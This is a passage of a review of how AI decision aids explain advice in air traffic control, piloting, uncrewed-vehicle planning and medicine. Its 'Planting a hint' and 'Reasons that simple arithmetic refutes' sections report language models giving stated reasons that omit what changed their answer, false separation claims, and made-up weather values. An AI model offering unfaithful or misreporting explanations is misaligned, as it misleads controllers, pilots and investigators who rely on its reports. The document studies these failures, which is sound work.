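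The assessors found several cases in which Falcon hadn't ensured separation. For Hawk, they noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. When an agent fails to ensure separation, a display that marks B as relevant and gives the predicted distance as 7 miles could be accurate and still reassure a controller who ought to object. The display would also have to show how close the aircraft might come if A climbed slowly. Mallard's simulations are meant to catch this kind of error before Mallard issues a clearance, but it hasn't yet taken the full exam.

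The exam tests an agent working alone, so it can't show whether a controller would notice an unsafe clearance offered as advice. The assessors' reports could help researchers find out, because they identify faulty clearances that an agent issued and explain what was wrong with them. Researchers could offer controllers a mix of these and sound clearances, with and without the circles and plans.

Karp and Iannotta describe plans for the project's next major trial, in 2026, which would compare an agent's results with those of human controllers. The agent would receive live data from the London centre and direct simulated copies of the aircraft while controllers directed the real ones. Data would flow only from the operations room to the agent, so the agent's instructions could not reach a real flight. In an earlier rehearsal with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000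 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above it and commented on its work. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising".

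## Reasons from neural networks and language models

Mallard, the Project Bluebird agent that works through a ranked list of strategies, records its search, so a controller can trace why it chose a clearance. A neural network trained by trial and error doesn't leave a record like this. It turns a description of the traffic into a few numbers, which somebody then has to interpret. A language model can easily write a reason in plain English, but that may not be the actual reason for its advice.

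### What a saliency map shows

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer one aircraft around one no-fly zone. The aircraft must cross a square 40 nautical miles wide from top to bottom, avoiding a circular zone in the middle with a radius of 5 miles. At each step the network turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps its heading.

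The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from points and penalties which ones score well. The program loses 200 points for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge of the square, and 2 for each step away from the target. It earns up to 200 for reaching the exit. The network receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. It estimates the future points for each of the three actions, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate.

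To explain a decision, the researchers calculate a saliency map, which shows how sensitive the highest value is to each input:

saliency of an input = change in the highest value ÷ small change in that input

Mathematically, this is the gradient of the highest value. Mehmeti and colleagues draw it as a bar chart with one bar per input. In their sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to it, and the bar for the target dominated afterwards. They interpret this as a shift of priority from safety to reaching the goal.

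The map doesn't show why the program chose one action over another, because it uses only the highest value. Suppose the network values a left turn at 41.0 and flying straight on at 40.2, so the program turns left, and the zone has the tallest bar. From the bar, the controller learns only that the 41.0 would change if the zone were slightly elsewhere. If a small shift of the zone lowered both values by 3 points, the bar would be tall, but left would still lead by 0.8 and the program would make the same choice.

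This zone also never moves, so the training data had no examples of what happens when it lies elsewhere. The height of the zone's bar may therefore be partly due to chance in training.

### Splitting the score

Reward decomposition comes closer to answering the controller's question. The network learns a separate value for each kind of point and adds them up to choose an action. In the invented example, the split might look like this:

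| Action | Safety | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −2.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| Fly straight on | −5.0 | 45.2 | 40.2 |
| Difference | +3.0 | −2.2 | +0.8 |

The program chooses left because this gains 3.0 points for safety and loses only 2.2 for efficiency. This explanation is faithful if the program chooses by the total. It can also be put in terms a controller can judge. The penalty for entering the zone is 200 points, so 3.0 points correspond to a 1.5 percentage point reduction in the risk of entering it, ignoring any discount for later points. If the penalty were below about 147 points and nothing else changed, the program would choose to fly straight on.

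However, the parts have to describe the same future flight. If the safety value were calculated for an aircraft that put avoiding risk above everything else from then on, and the efficiency value for one that took the shortest path, their sum would describe a flight that the program would never make. The estimates can also be wrong, and a lead of 0.8 may be smaller than the network's usual error.

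Mehmeti and colleagues list reward decomposition as a planned improvement and publish no values split by reward component. They show one sample flight and report no test with controllers, so their claim that the map strengthens trust is untested. Other researchers have tested similar highlighting of medical images with doctors.

### Language models that direct aircraft

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers can also let it call other programs, known as tools, and read their output. In an early example, *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) gave a language model tools to resolve conflicts between aircraft in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator.

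The agent has five tools, which list all aircraft, describe the conflicts, send a command, monitor the traffic for a while, and search a library of past solutions. In one run with three converging aircraft, the agent fetched the data, turned one aircraft to a heading of 225 degrees and checked again. It then had a second aircraft descend 2,000 feet to remove the remaining conflict. At the end of a run, the agent can summarise what it did and why.

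The researchers also tried dividing the work among a planner, an executor that turns the plan into commands, and a verifier that looks for remaining conflicts. They tested two language models on 120 imminent conflicts with two, three or four aircraft:

| Set-up | Resolved with GPT-4o | Resolved with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 112 | 62 |
| Single agent with library | 119 | 91 |
| Planner, executor and verifier | 116 | 115 |
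| The same three with library | 116 | 115 |

The results with the library need some caution. It held 110 documents out of a possible 120, which suggests that they came from the same 120 conflicts used to test the agents. If so, an agent could look up a solution to the conflict it was facing. The researchers later improved the instructions and got most of the failed cases to succeed, but they reran only those cases, so the new instructions might have made some of the earlier successes fail.

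A conflict counted as resolved as long as the aircraft stayed far enough apart. Project Bluebird's agents also met that standard in their exam, but they still failed on safety.

### Reasons that simple arithmetic refutes

Andriuškevičius and Sun write that their agents give "human-level text explanations", but no controllers rated the explanations, and some were plainly false. In one failed case, the Llama planner sent one aircraft to 15,500 feet and another to 16,000 feet, and described the resulting 500 feet of separation as "more than the required 2,000 ft".

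A plan from a failed GPT-4o case contains a less obvious error. It assigns 26,200 feet to FLIGHT1, 25,000 to FLIGHT2, 27,800 to FLIGHT3 and 30,000 to FLIGHT4, and states that all aircraft in conflict will be at least 2,000 feet apart. FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT2 would be only 1,200 feet apart, although the plan lists separation from FLIGHT1 as a reason for FLIGHT2's descent. That separation would meet the usual minimum of 1,000 feet but not the plan's 2,000-foot requirement.

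Andriuškevičius and Sun use this plan to illustrate a different fault. The executor never sent the instructions for FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT3 to maintain their altitudes, so a controller who read the plan would have misunderstood what the program had done.

The library contains reasons that are doubtful in a less obvious way. The program labels a past command as helpful if the simulator shows that it removed at least one conflict. The language model then adds an explanation. For one unhelpful 30-degree turn, the model wrote that the turn hadn't changed the aircraft's path enough. That may be right, but the program didn't test a larger turn.

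### Sounding right

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between fluency and correctness. Nine models played the controller, answering the pilot's transmissions from a real flight around San Francisco Bay. Another language model judged their replies and gave them about 4.1 out of 5 for both call-sign handling and brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness.

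A human expert who checked 180 of the replies was more lenient, rating correctness at 3.8 compared with the judge's 2.9. The expert also rated correctness lowest of the qualities, but could see the judge's scores when rating, which may have brought the expert's ratings closer to them.

Giving the models a full transcript of another flight made their replies more like a real controller's, but didn't significantly raise the judge's overall rating. When given the real controller's earlier transmissions, which included winds and pressure settings, the models included such figures without being asked and made up the values.

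The models had no radar picture or live weather, so their task was harder than advising with full data. They also wrote instructions rather than reasons. The result is still relevant to written reasons because, as Ghazanfari and colleagues point out, people use fluency as a cue for how closely to check what they hear.

Using a language model doesn't guarantee an explanation in words either. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to steer an aircraft past five others. The model succeeded in up to 96.1% of cases, compared with 65.9% for a baseline. Its prompt describes the traffic in sentences but instructs it to output only one of five turns. A controller who wanted to know why it chose a left turn would face much the same problem as with the network that Mehmeti and colleagues trained.

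### What pilots have tried

Pilots have tested several language-model assistants, mostly in small groups. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4o to the X-Plane flight simulator. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages, here in the aircraft's manuals, and passes them to the language model with the question. The model also receives live flight data, the weather and a list of nearby airports.

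Three professional pilots flew two emergencies in an Airbus A320. In the first, the assistant identified a possible fuel leak and ranked airports by runway length, weather and distance. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the assistant advised the crew to land because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed in the air.

The pilots liked being told where they could go and why. They also wanted the system to have more data on runway directions and official notices, which report temporary problems such as closed runways. Without those notices, it could recommend a closed runway, much as the diversion assistant in the experiment with 32 pilots recommended Hanover without data on traffic. Pilots who followed the advice finished sooner, but Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge that finishing sooner isn't necessarily a measure of success.

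The same Stanford laboratory has since tested an AI assistant in a real aircraft. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes how 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with an assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed confusing failures. They were still analysing the results in January 2026.

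*A Pilot Study*, published by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues in 2025, reports a more worrying result from a simulator experiment with 23 pilots. The pilots flew a fully loaded light aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model with access to manuals and other flying material. The other had LISA, the researchers' own program, which compares the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked.

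| Scenario | Pilots with Claude who succeeded | Pilots with LISA who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Engine short of power: reject the take-off | 0% | 80% |
| Sound engine: climb clear of the mountains | 36% | 100% |

The researchers report that the language model led directly to two of the crashes. However, pilots using Claude had to know what to ask, while LISA alerted pilots without being asked, so the table mostly compares a question-and-answer assistant with an alarm. No group flew without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether Claude left pilots worse off than they would have been alone.

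In other tests, the pilots had less to decide. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), eight pilots worked through checklists in a virtual-reality cockpit while a language model controlled whether guidance appeared as text, sound or a visual cue, and how detailed it was. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), Dantas had three Brazilian fighter pilots rate 15 answers about air combat tactics, five from each of three language models. The average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5.

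Three raters are too few for those averages to show which model is best, and Dantas calls the results exploratory. But all three pilots gave all three models a 3 for their answers about the weaknesses of one formation, and the fault was probably in the search that the models shared. The search selected five passages from the manual, but because of a length limit, only about three reached the model in full.

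None of these five tests involved controllers or dispatchers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes language-model assistants for flight operations as proposals. One planning system, FRAMe, which Ghazanfari and colleagues summarise, produced valid plans in up to 93.8% of cases, and even at that rate a dispatcher would have to find the roughly 6 in 100 cases where it did not.

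### Planting a hint

*LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the faithfulness of an explanation from its plausibility. Researchers can easily measure plausibility and miss faithfulness. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a program that uses a language model to check whether pilots repeat a controller's instructions correctly. Its developers could compare its corrections with answers marked by people, but they had no reference explanations, so they used two other language models to score the program's explanations. These two models gave similar scores for accuracy, but neither had access to what had led the first model to its verdict.

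To test faithfulness, researchers can change something that they know affects the answer:

1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as "an expert thinks the answer is C".
3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of the written explanations acknowledge the hint.

Suppose researchers ask a language model to resolve a conflict, and it turns aircraft A. They repeat the request with the added line "the supervisor would descend B", and the model descends B instead. If it explains that a descent gives separation sooner, that may well be true, but the explanation omits the added line, which changed the answer. The researchers would have to repeat both versions several times to check that the line caused the change, because a model's answers can also vary by chance.

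In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so these figures may not hold for the models an airline would buy today.

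The test can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a model that mentions the hint may still leave out something else. The model can also easily use a short hint without writing anything down. A long calculation may be harder to leave out, because the model may need the written steps to reach the answer.

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) contains 300 multiple-choice questions on regulations and airport operations. Aviation researchers could add a false hint to each question, then measure how often the hint misleads a model and, when it does, how often the model's explanation mentions the hint.

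Unfaithful reasons might do most harm after the event. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, finds that controllers clearly need explanations when they document decisions or write reports, but are less likely to want one when the advice matches their own plan. An invented reason in such a report would mislead an investigator about the cause of an incident.

### Checking the figures

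A controller who wants to know whether a manoeuvre is safe may not need to know what led the model to propose it. A separate program can check any figures in the written reason, even if the reason is unfaithful. For the Llama plan, the program would subtract 15,500 from 16,000, compare the result with 2,000, and reject the plan before the controller saw it.

How much a program can check depends on what the model wrote. Suppose it recommends that B descend to avoid A:

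| Written reason | Possible check |
|---|---|
| "B will pass 1,200 feet below A" | Calculate both altitudes at the closest point of approach |
| "Descending delays B less than turning" | Simulate both manoeuvres and compare the arrival times |
| "No other aircraft is affected" | Calculate B's distance from every other aircraft on the new path |
| "This is the most natural solution" | None, unless someone defines "natural" |

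The first two statements could be true even if B descended into the path of a third aircraft that the model didn't mention. The program therefore has to test the whole manoeuvre as well as the claims in the text. It also needs its own traffic data. Andriuškevičius and Sun found that their agents sometimes misread the simulator's output, and a check that used the misread figures would repeat the mistake.

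A second language model is a weaker check. In one system, the model used as a verifier sometimes intervened before an aircraft had finished changing altitude, and in one case its new plan made two aircraft climb towards each other.

Similarly, *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) has language models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and compares their actions with the aircraft's handbook. The models left out steps in some runs, and sometimes followed general flying knowledge when the aircraft required something else. A pilot could easily overlook a missing step in a fluent explanation, but a program that compares the actions with the handbook can find it.

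Designers can also leave the search for solutions to conventional software. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a solver generates the alternatives and a language model filters and ranks them by rules in ordinary language. Controllers could then change their preferences without reprogramming the solver. The method worked in most tests on synthetic data, though the failures revealed several limitations. A program can check whether the model correctly applied a rule such as "no turns of more than 20 degrees" to each alternative, but "prefer simple solutions" requires much more interpretation by the model, and its explanation of why one alternative is simpler may again be unfaithful.

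The solver could also supply the figures for the explanation, so that the language model writes only the words around them. The display might then mark a figure such as "1,200 feet" as checked. A trial would have to test whether controllers understood that the mark applied to the figure and not to the rest of the sentence.

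## Choosing between computer-made plans for uncrewed vehicles

A series of laboratory experiments with simulated uncrewed vehicles includes deliberately faulty advice, unlike most of the aviation trials described so far. A computer offers participants two plans and recommends one, sometimes the wrong one. The researchers vary how much the screen shows about the computer's reasoning. People have generally done better with more information, but mainly because they accepted more of the good plans.

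### What the program is doing, why, and what it expects

Many of these experiments follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The model sorts the information that a program can give into three levels:

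- **Level 1** covers the program's goals and what it proposes to do.
- **Level 2** adds its reasons.
- **Level 3** adds what it expects to happen if the operator follows the advice, and how uncertain that is.

Suppose a program proposes sending a boat and a drone to the harbour entrance of a military base. At Level 2, it might also show that these are the two fastest vehicles with cameras. At Level 3, it might show an estimated arrival time of six minutes and a warning that fog could delay the boat.

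The model doesn't specify how designers should present this information, so "high transparency" can mean different things in different experiments. A display that covers all three levels may still give reasons that don't match how the system chose its plan.

### Plan A and Plan B

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test. Participants gave orders to several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, and for every mission the program offered a top recommendation, Plan A, and a second choice, Plan B. Each participant used three displays, one covering Level 1, one covering Levels 1 and 2, and one covering all three levels.

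Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that when people had more information, they used the advice more accurately, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. They also trusted the program more and found it easier to use.

The fullest display added both expected outcomes and uncertainty, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty to a display didn't raise trust any further.

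In 2020, Stowers and colleagues found a similar gain in accuracy. But a year later, Bhaskara and colleagues found that, with more information, participants agreed with the program more often, rejected fewer of its wrong plans, and became worse overall at telling right plans from wrong ones.

### A storm on the route

The most detailed evidence comes from Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia, which has used much the same task in several experiments. Participants choose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others can discover it, and lower scores are better. The three criteria have different weights on each mission. Symbols on the map show conditions such as storms, and a symbol on a vehicle's path changes one of that vehicle's scores.

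In an invented mission, a storm adds 12 minutes to vehicle 1's journey:

| Criterion | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 45% | 20 + 12 = 32 | 26 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 30 | 40 |
| Fuel | 10% | 50 | 35 |

Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it is better on time and fuel, which together carry 55% of the weight. If the program doesn't account for the storm, it estimates vehicle 1's travel time at 20 minutes. Vehicle 1 then appears better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90% of the weight, and becomes Plan A.

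The low-transparency display shows the map, the scores, the weights and the recommendation. The high-transparency display adds bar graphs of the program's calculation, with a symbol and a number for each condition the program took into account. In this example, the map shows a storm on vehicle 1's path, but the graph has no storm symbol above that vehicle's bar. A participant who compares the two can see that the program missed the storm.

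The program can also include the storm but get its effect wrong. If it adds 4 minutes, it still recommends the wrong vehicle, but if it adds 10, it recommends the right one despite the incorrect figure. The researchers included some of these harmless errors so that participants couldn't simply reject Plan A whenever they noticed a mistake.

### More good plans accepted, but few extra errors caught

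*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared the high-transparency display with a medium one, which showed the program's final scores but not how it reached them. The 2024 experiment compared low with high transparency, as did two further experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025).

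| Experiment | Participants | Good plans accepted, less → more information | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | 88% → 94% | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73%, not significant |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first | 73 | 88% → 92% | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second | 88 | Significant rise | No significant change |

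In the 2023 row, an acceptance counts only if the participant also judged correctly whether the program's information was accurate.

The 2025 paper combines six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency made decisions faster and more accurate, lowered workload and raised trust. It didn't make people reject wrong plans more often, and it made them more inclined to agree with the program.

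These papers summarise accuracy with a measure from signal detection theory called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of wrong plans accepted)

Here z converts a share into its distance from 50% on a normal curve. In the 2024 experiment, participants with the low-transparency display accepted 86% of the good plans and 28% of the wrong ones, which gives 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66. With high transparency, the shares were 91% and 27%, which gives 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95. Good plans account for nearly all of the increase, so a higher d′ doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors. (The published averages, calculated separately for each person, are 1.81 and 2.15.)

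The gain is still useful. The program in that experiment was right on 75% of missions. By the same figures, participants chose correctly on about 82% of missions with low transparency and 86% with high transparency. They had been right on 83% of practice missions without the program. The basic recommendation may therefore have added little to what they could do alone, while with the fuller display they did better than both the program and their own practice score. But the practice score may understate what they could do alone, because they did those missions first, while they were still learning.

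### When the program is usually right

In the 2023 experiment, the program gave both the right plan and accurate information on either 65% or 90% of missions. With the medium-transparency display, participants who had the less reliable program rejected more of its good plans, a form of underreliance. The high-transparency display removed this difference. A display that lets people check each case can keep them from rejecting good advice from a program that is often wrong.

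High transparency did less to protect people against overreliance when the program was more reliable. Participants with the high-transparency display rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the less reliable program, but 65% of those from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a program less closely when it is nearly always right. The evidence for this difference is modest, because the overall test of whether reliability affected rejections wasn't significant. It is still a concern for aviation, because a program that was wrong a third of the time, as the less reliable one was, would be unlikely to enter service.

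Letting people decide when to see more information didn't help either. In the 2025 experiments, participants who could choose the high-transparency display did so on about 41% of missions, mostly those they found harder, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They didn't choose it more often when a mistake meant a larger cut in their bonus, although an earlier experiment had found that people checked advice more when mistakes were penalized more heavily.

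### Confidence labels

The 2024 experiment also tested whether showing the program's confidence helps. About half the participants saw "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" beside each recommendation, and had learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the program was right on 45 of the 50 marked "highly confident" and 30 of the 50 marked "somewhat confident".

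The confidence labels made no overall difference. When the program was only somewhat confident, participants rejected 74% of the wrong plans, compared with 64% when it was highly confident, but they also accepted fewer of the good ones (87%, compared with 91%). Someone who can't check a plan should accept it even at 60% confidence. The label shows which plans are most worth checking, but not what is wrong with them.

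McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with icing had a more favourable result. Pilots who saw the program's confidence level for each case were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the program's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. Some pilots therefore rejected low-confidence advice even when it was right.

### Information without a recommendation

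If a recommendation discourages checking, a designer might leave it out and show the calculations instead. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). Each student worked through 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. A third of the students saw no calculations, a third saw only the final scores, and a third saw the scores and how the program had worked them out.

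Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the program's information was accurate (94% correct, compared with 93% with a recommendation), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% of missions, compared with 89%).

The calculations significantly improved participants' choices only when shown with a recommendation. This doesn't prove that the two work better together, because the test for an interaction wasn't significant. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that people choose better from evidence alone, which Miller's evaluative AI relies on. The task was also much simpler than a diversion, and both vehicles were already on the screen, so participants didn't have to think of options themselves.

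### Telling people the rules in advance

An explanation can also come before the work starts. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a ship away from a collision with advice from a program that was right in 28 of 32 cases. Under the rules at sea, the ship that has to give way should normally pass behind the other one, which usually means turning right. In an earlier version of the experiment, students followed 89% of the advice to turn right but only 63% of the advice to turn left. The program's advice didn't take this rule into account, and students who followed the rule instead passed much closer to the other ship.

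The researchers then added the rule to the program's criteria, alongside safety and efficiency, and told the students about all three in advance. Students followed the advice more often and performed better. Because the researchers had changed both the program and the explanation, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Students may have accepted more of the advice because it now agreed with a rule they knew, much as controllers tend to prefer advice that resembles their own solutions. In a second experiment, showing the program's confidence didn't help.

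### A Mars probe and an AI that fails in certain weather

When a program fails under particular conditions, people can learn to recognize the pattern. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, used an AI that failed this way in an experiment about landing a probe on Mars. Participants looked at six charts of a proposed trajectory, showing heating, acceleration and other factors, and decided whether to land or abort. They then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in specific weather conditions.

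The study compared 180 participants in four groups. One group saw only the charts and the AI's verdict. Another first saw three screens about the environment, including the weather. A third got a one-sentence explanation of the verdict that named the charts supposedly supporting it. The fourth got both the screens and the explanation. When the AI was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict, so a careful reader could catch the mistake.

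About 70% of final decisions were correct in the group without help, and about 80% in the other groups. Results did not differ significantly between information about the environment and explanations.

Srivastava and Feigh conclude that people who saw the environment were better at identifying when the AI fails. Their published results don't include a direct measure of this, such as asking participants to name the dangerous weather or predict the next failure. People who got only an explanation and never saw the weather also agreed with wrong verdicts less often. Participants could have judged each trajectory better without learning the pattern of failures, which would have been hard to learn in ten trials with no feedback.

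The comparison has other weaknesses. The data for the group without help and the group that saw only the environment came from earlier experiments. Participants who saw the environment were also told whether the AI rated the conditions as risky, and this rating was always correct, so they had a reliable clue as well as background information.

The claim that information about the environment reduces overreliance is also uncertain. It is based on how often people changed their decisions to match the AI's. People with only an explanation did this slightly more, but the measure doesn't separate changes to right verdicts from changes to wrong ones. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, also doesn't match the published test statistic, which gives about 0.02.

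### Why transparency does better in these experiments

Reviews generally favour transparency. Pharmer and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis of pooled earlier results by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and greater dependence on the automation. But in many studies of transparency, participants do something other than judge advice. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, participants responded to a program's proposals in only six studies, about a third of those reviewed.

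The participants in the vehicle experiments were mostly students, who may gain more from a display than experts who have their own quick methods. Fuller displays made no overall difference for the controllers in the MAHALO trials. But inexperience can't fully explain the difference in results, since explanations increased overreliance among the lay people in Zhang's experiment when the decisions were hardest. The 2024 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues cites four studies with experts as generally supporting transparency. One of these, NASA's 2016 experiment, included no wrong advice, and the paper describes its participants as soldiers although they were airline pilots.

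Noticing an error is more helpful when there are only two options. If Plan A is wrong, Plan B is right, whereas a pilot who rejects Hanover still has to find a better airport. Having only two options probably raises everyone's scores, but it can't explain the benefit of transparency in the Australian experiments, because participants with more information didn't reject more wrong plans.

Having a clear right answer matters more, because it allowed the researchers to tell participants after every mission whether they and the program had been right. In the second 2025 experiment, high transparency made no difference in the first block of 50 missions but improved accuracy in the third. People apparently needed practice to use the display well. Pilots get far less practice at diversions, and often have no agreed right answer to learn from.

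The best-supported reason is that the screen showed everything participants needed to check the advice. In the 2023 experiment, participants with the high-transparency display could compare the program's calculation with the map item by item. They made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds with the medium-transparency display. In the diversion experiment, by contrast, the screen didn't show the traffic at Hanover.

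Even when the display showed all the facts, participants in the Australian experiments accepted about a quarter to a third of the wrong plans. The experiments didn't include eye tracking, so it isn't clear whether participants overlooked the missing symbols or saw them and misjudged their importance. Gegoff and colleagues think their symbols and graphs were quicker to use than the text in many other studies, which could partly explain why results differ so much between experiments with similar tasks.

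Participants in most of these experiments also had no other task. When the Australian researchers added a second task or shortened the time available, people used the advice less accurately, and high transparency didn't make up for the loss. A crew dealing with an engine failure may have both other tasks and little time.

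## What happened when doctors were given explanations

Medical researchers have tested explanations on hundreds of practising clinicians, far more professionals than took part in the aviation trials. In several of these experiments, some of the AI's advice was wrong.

### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure.

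Each clinician first assessed two patients alone, then six more with an AI model's assessment. Three of the AI assessments came from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

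About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map over the X-ray that marked the areas with most influence on the model. The sound model's map marked relevant parts of the lungs. The biased model's map marked signs of age, such as low bone density. Adding the published changes to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% gives these results:

| Advice | Accuracy without heat map | Accuracy with heat map |
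|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased model. They recovered 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The Hospitalist reports that the biased advice mainly lowered specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

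This fault was visible on the screen, unlike the missing traffic data on the flight to Hamburg. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant it to be obvious and expected participants to notice. But to recognise the fault, a clinician has to know that a coloured collarbone means the model used that area, and then conclude that the model is unreliable. A clinician who mistakes the colours for signs of disease may find the map reassuring.

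Heat maps have added little to doctors' accuracy, even when the AI's advice was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a better result for explained advice, but all the advice in that study was correct.

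### Advice from language models

Doctors may find written reasons from a language model easier to judge than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
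|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right from those in which it was wrong.

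Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format. When the researchers compared only cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though they note that this leaves out cases in which the advice made a larger difference.

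The result for the list of five diagnoses suggests that showing alternatives may not prevent overreliance. Radiologists could see four other possibilities but still mostly followed GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong. However, that first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in this format and in four or five in the others, so the groups did not face the same errors.

Another approach is to cite sources that the doctor can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the program's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the program's answer and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected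 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the sources:

| Before the advice | At least one source seemed to support the program | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, program right | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, program wrong | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

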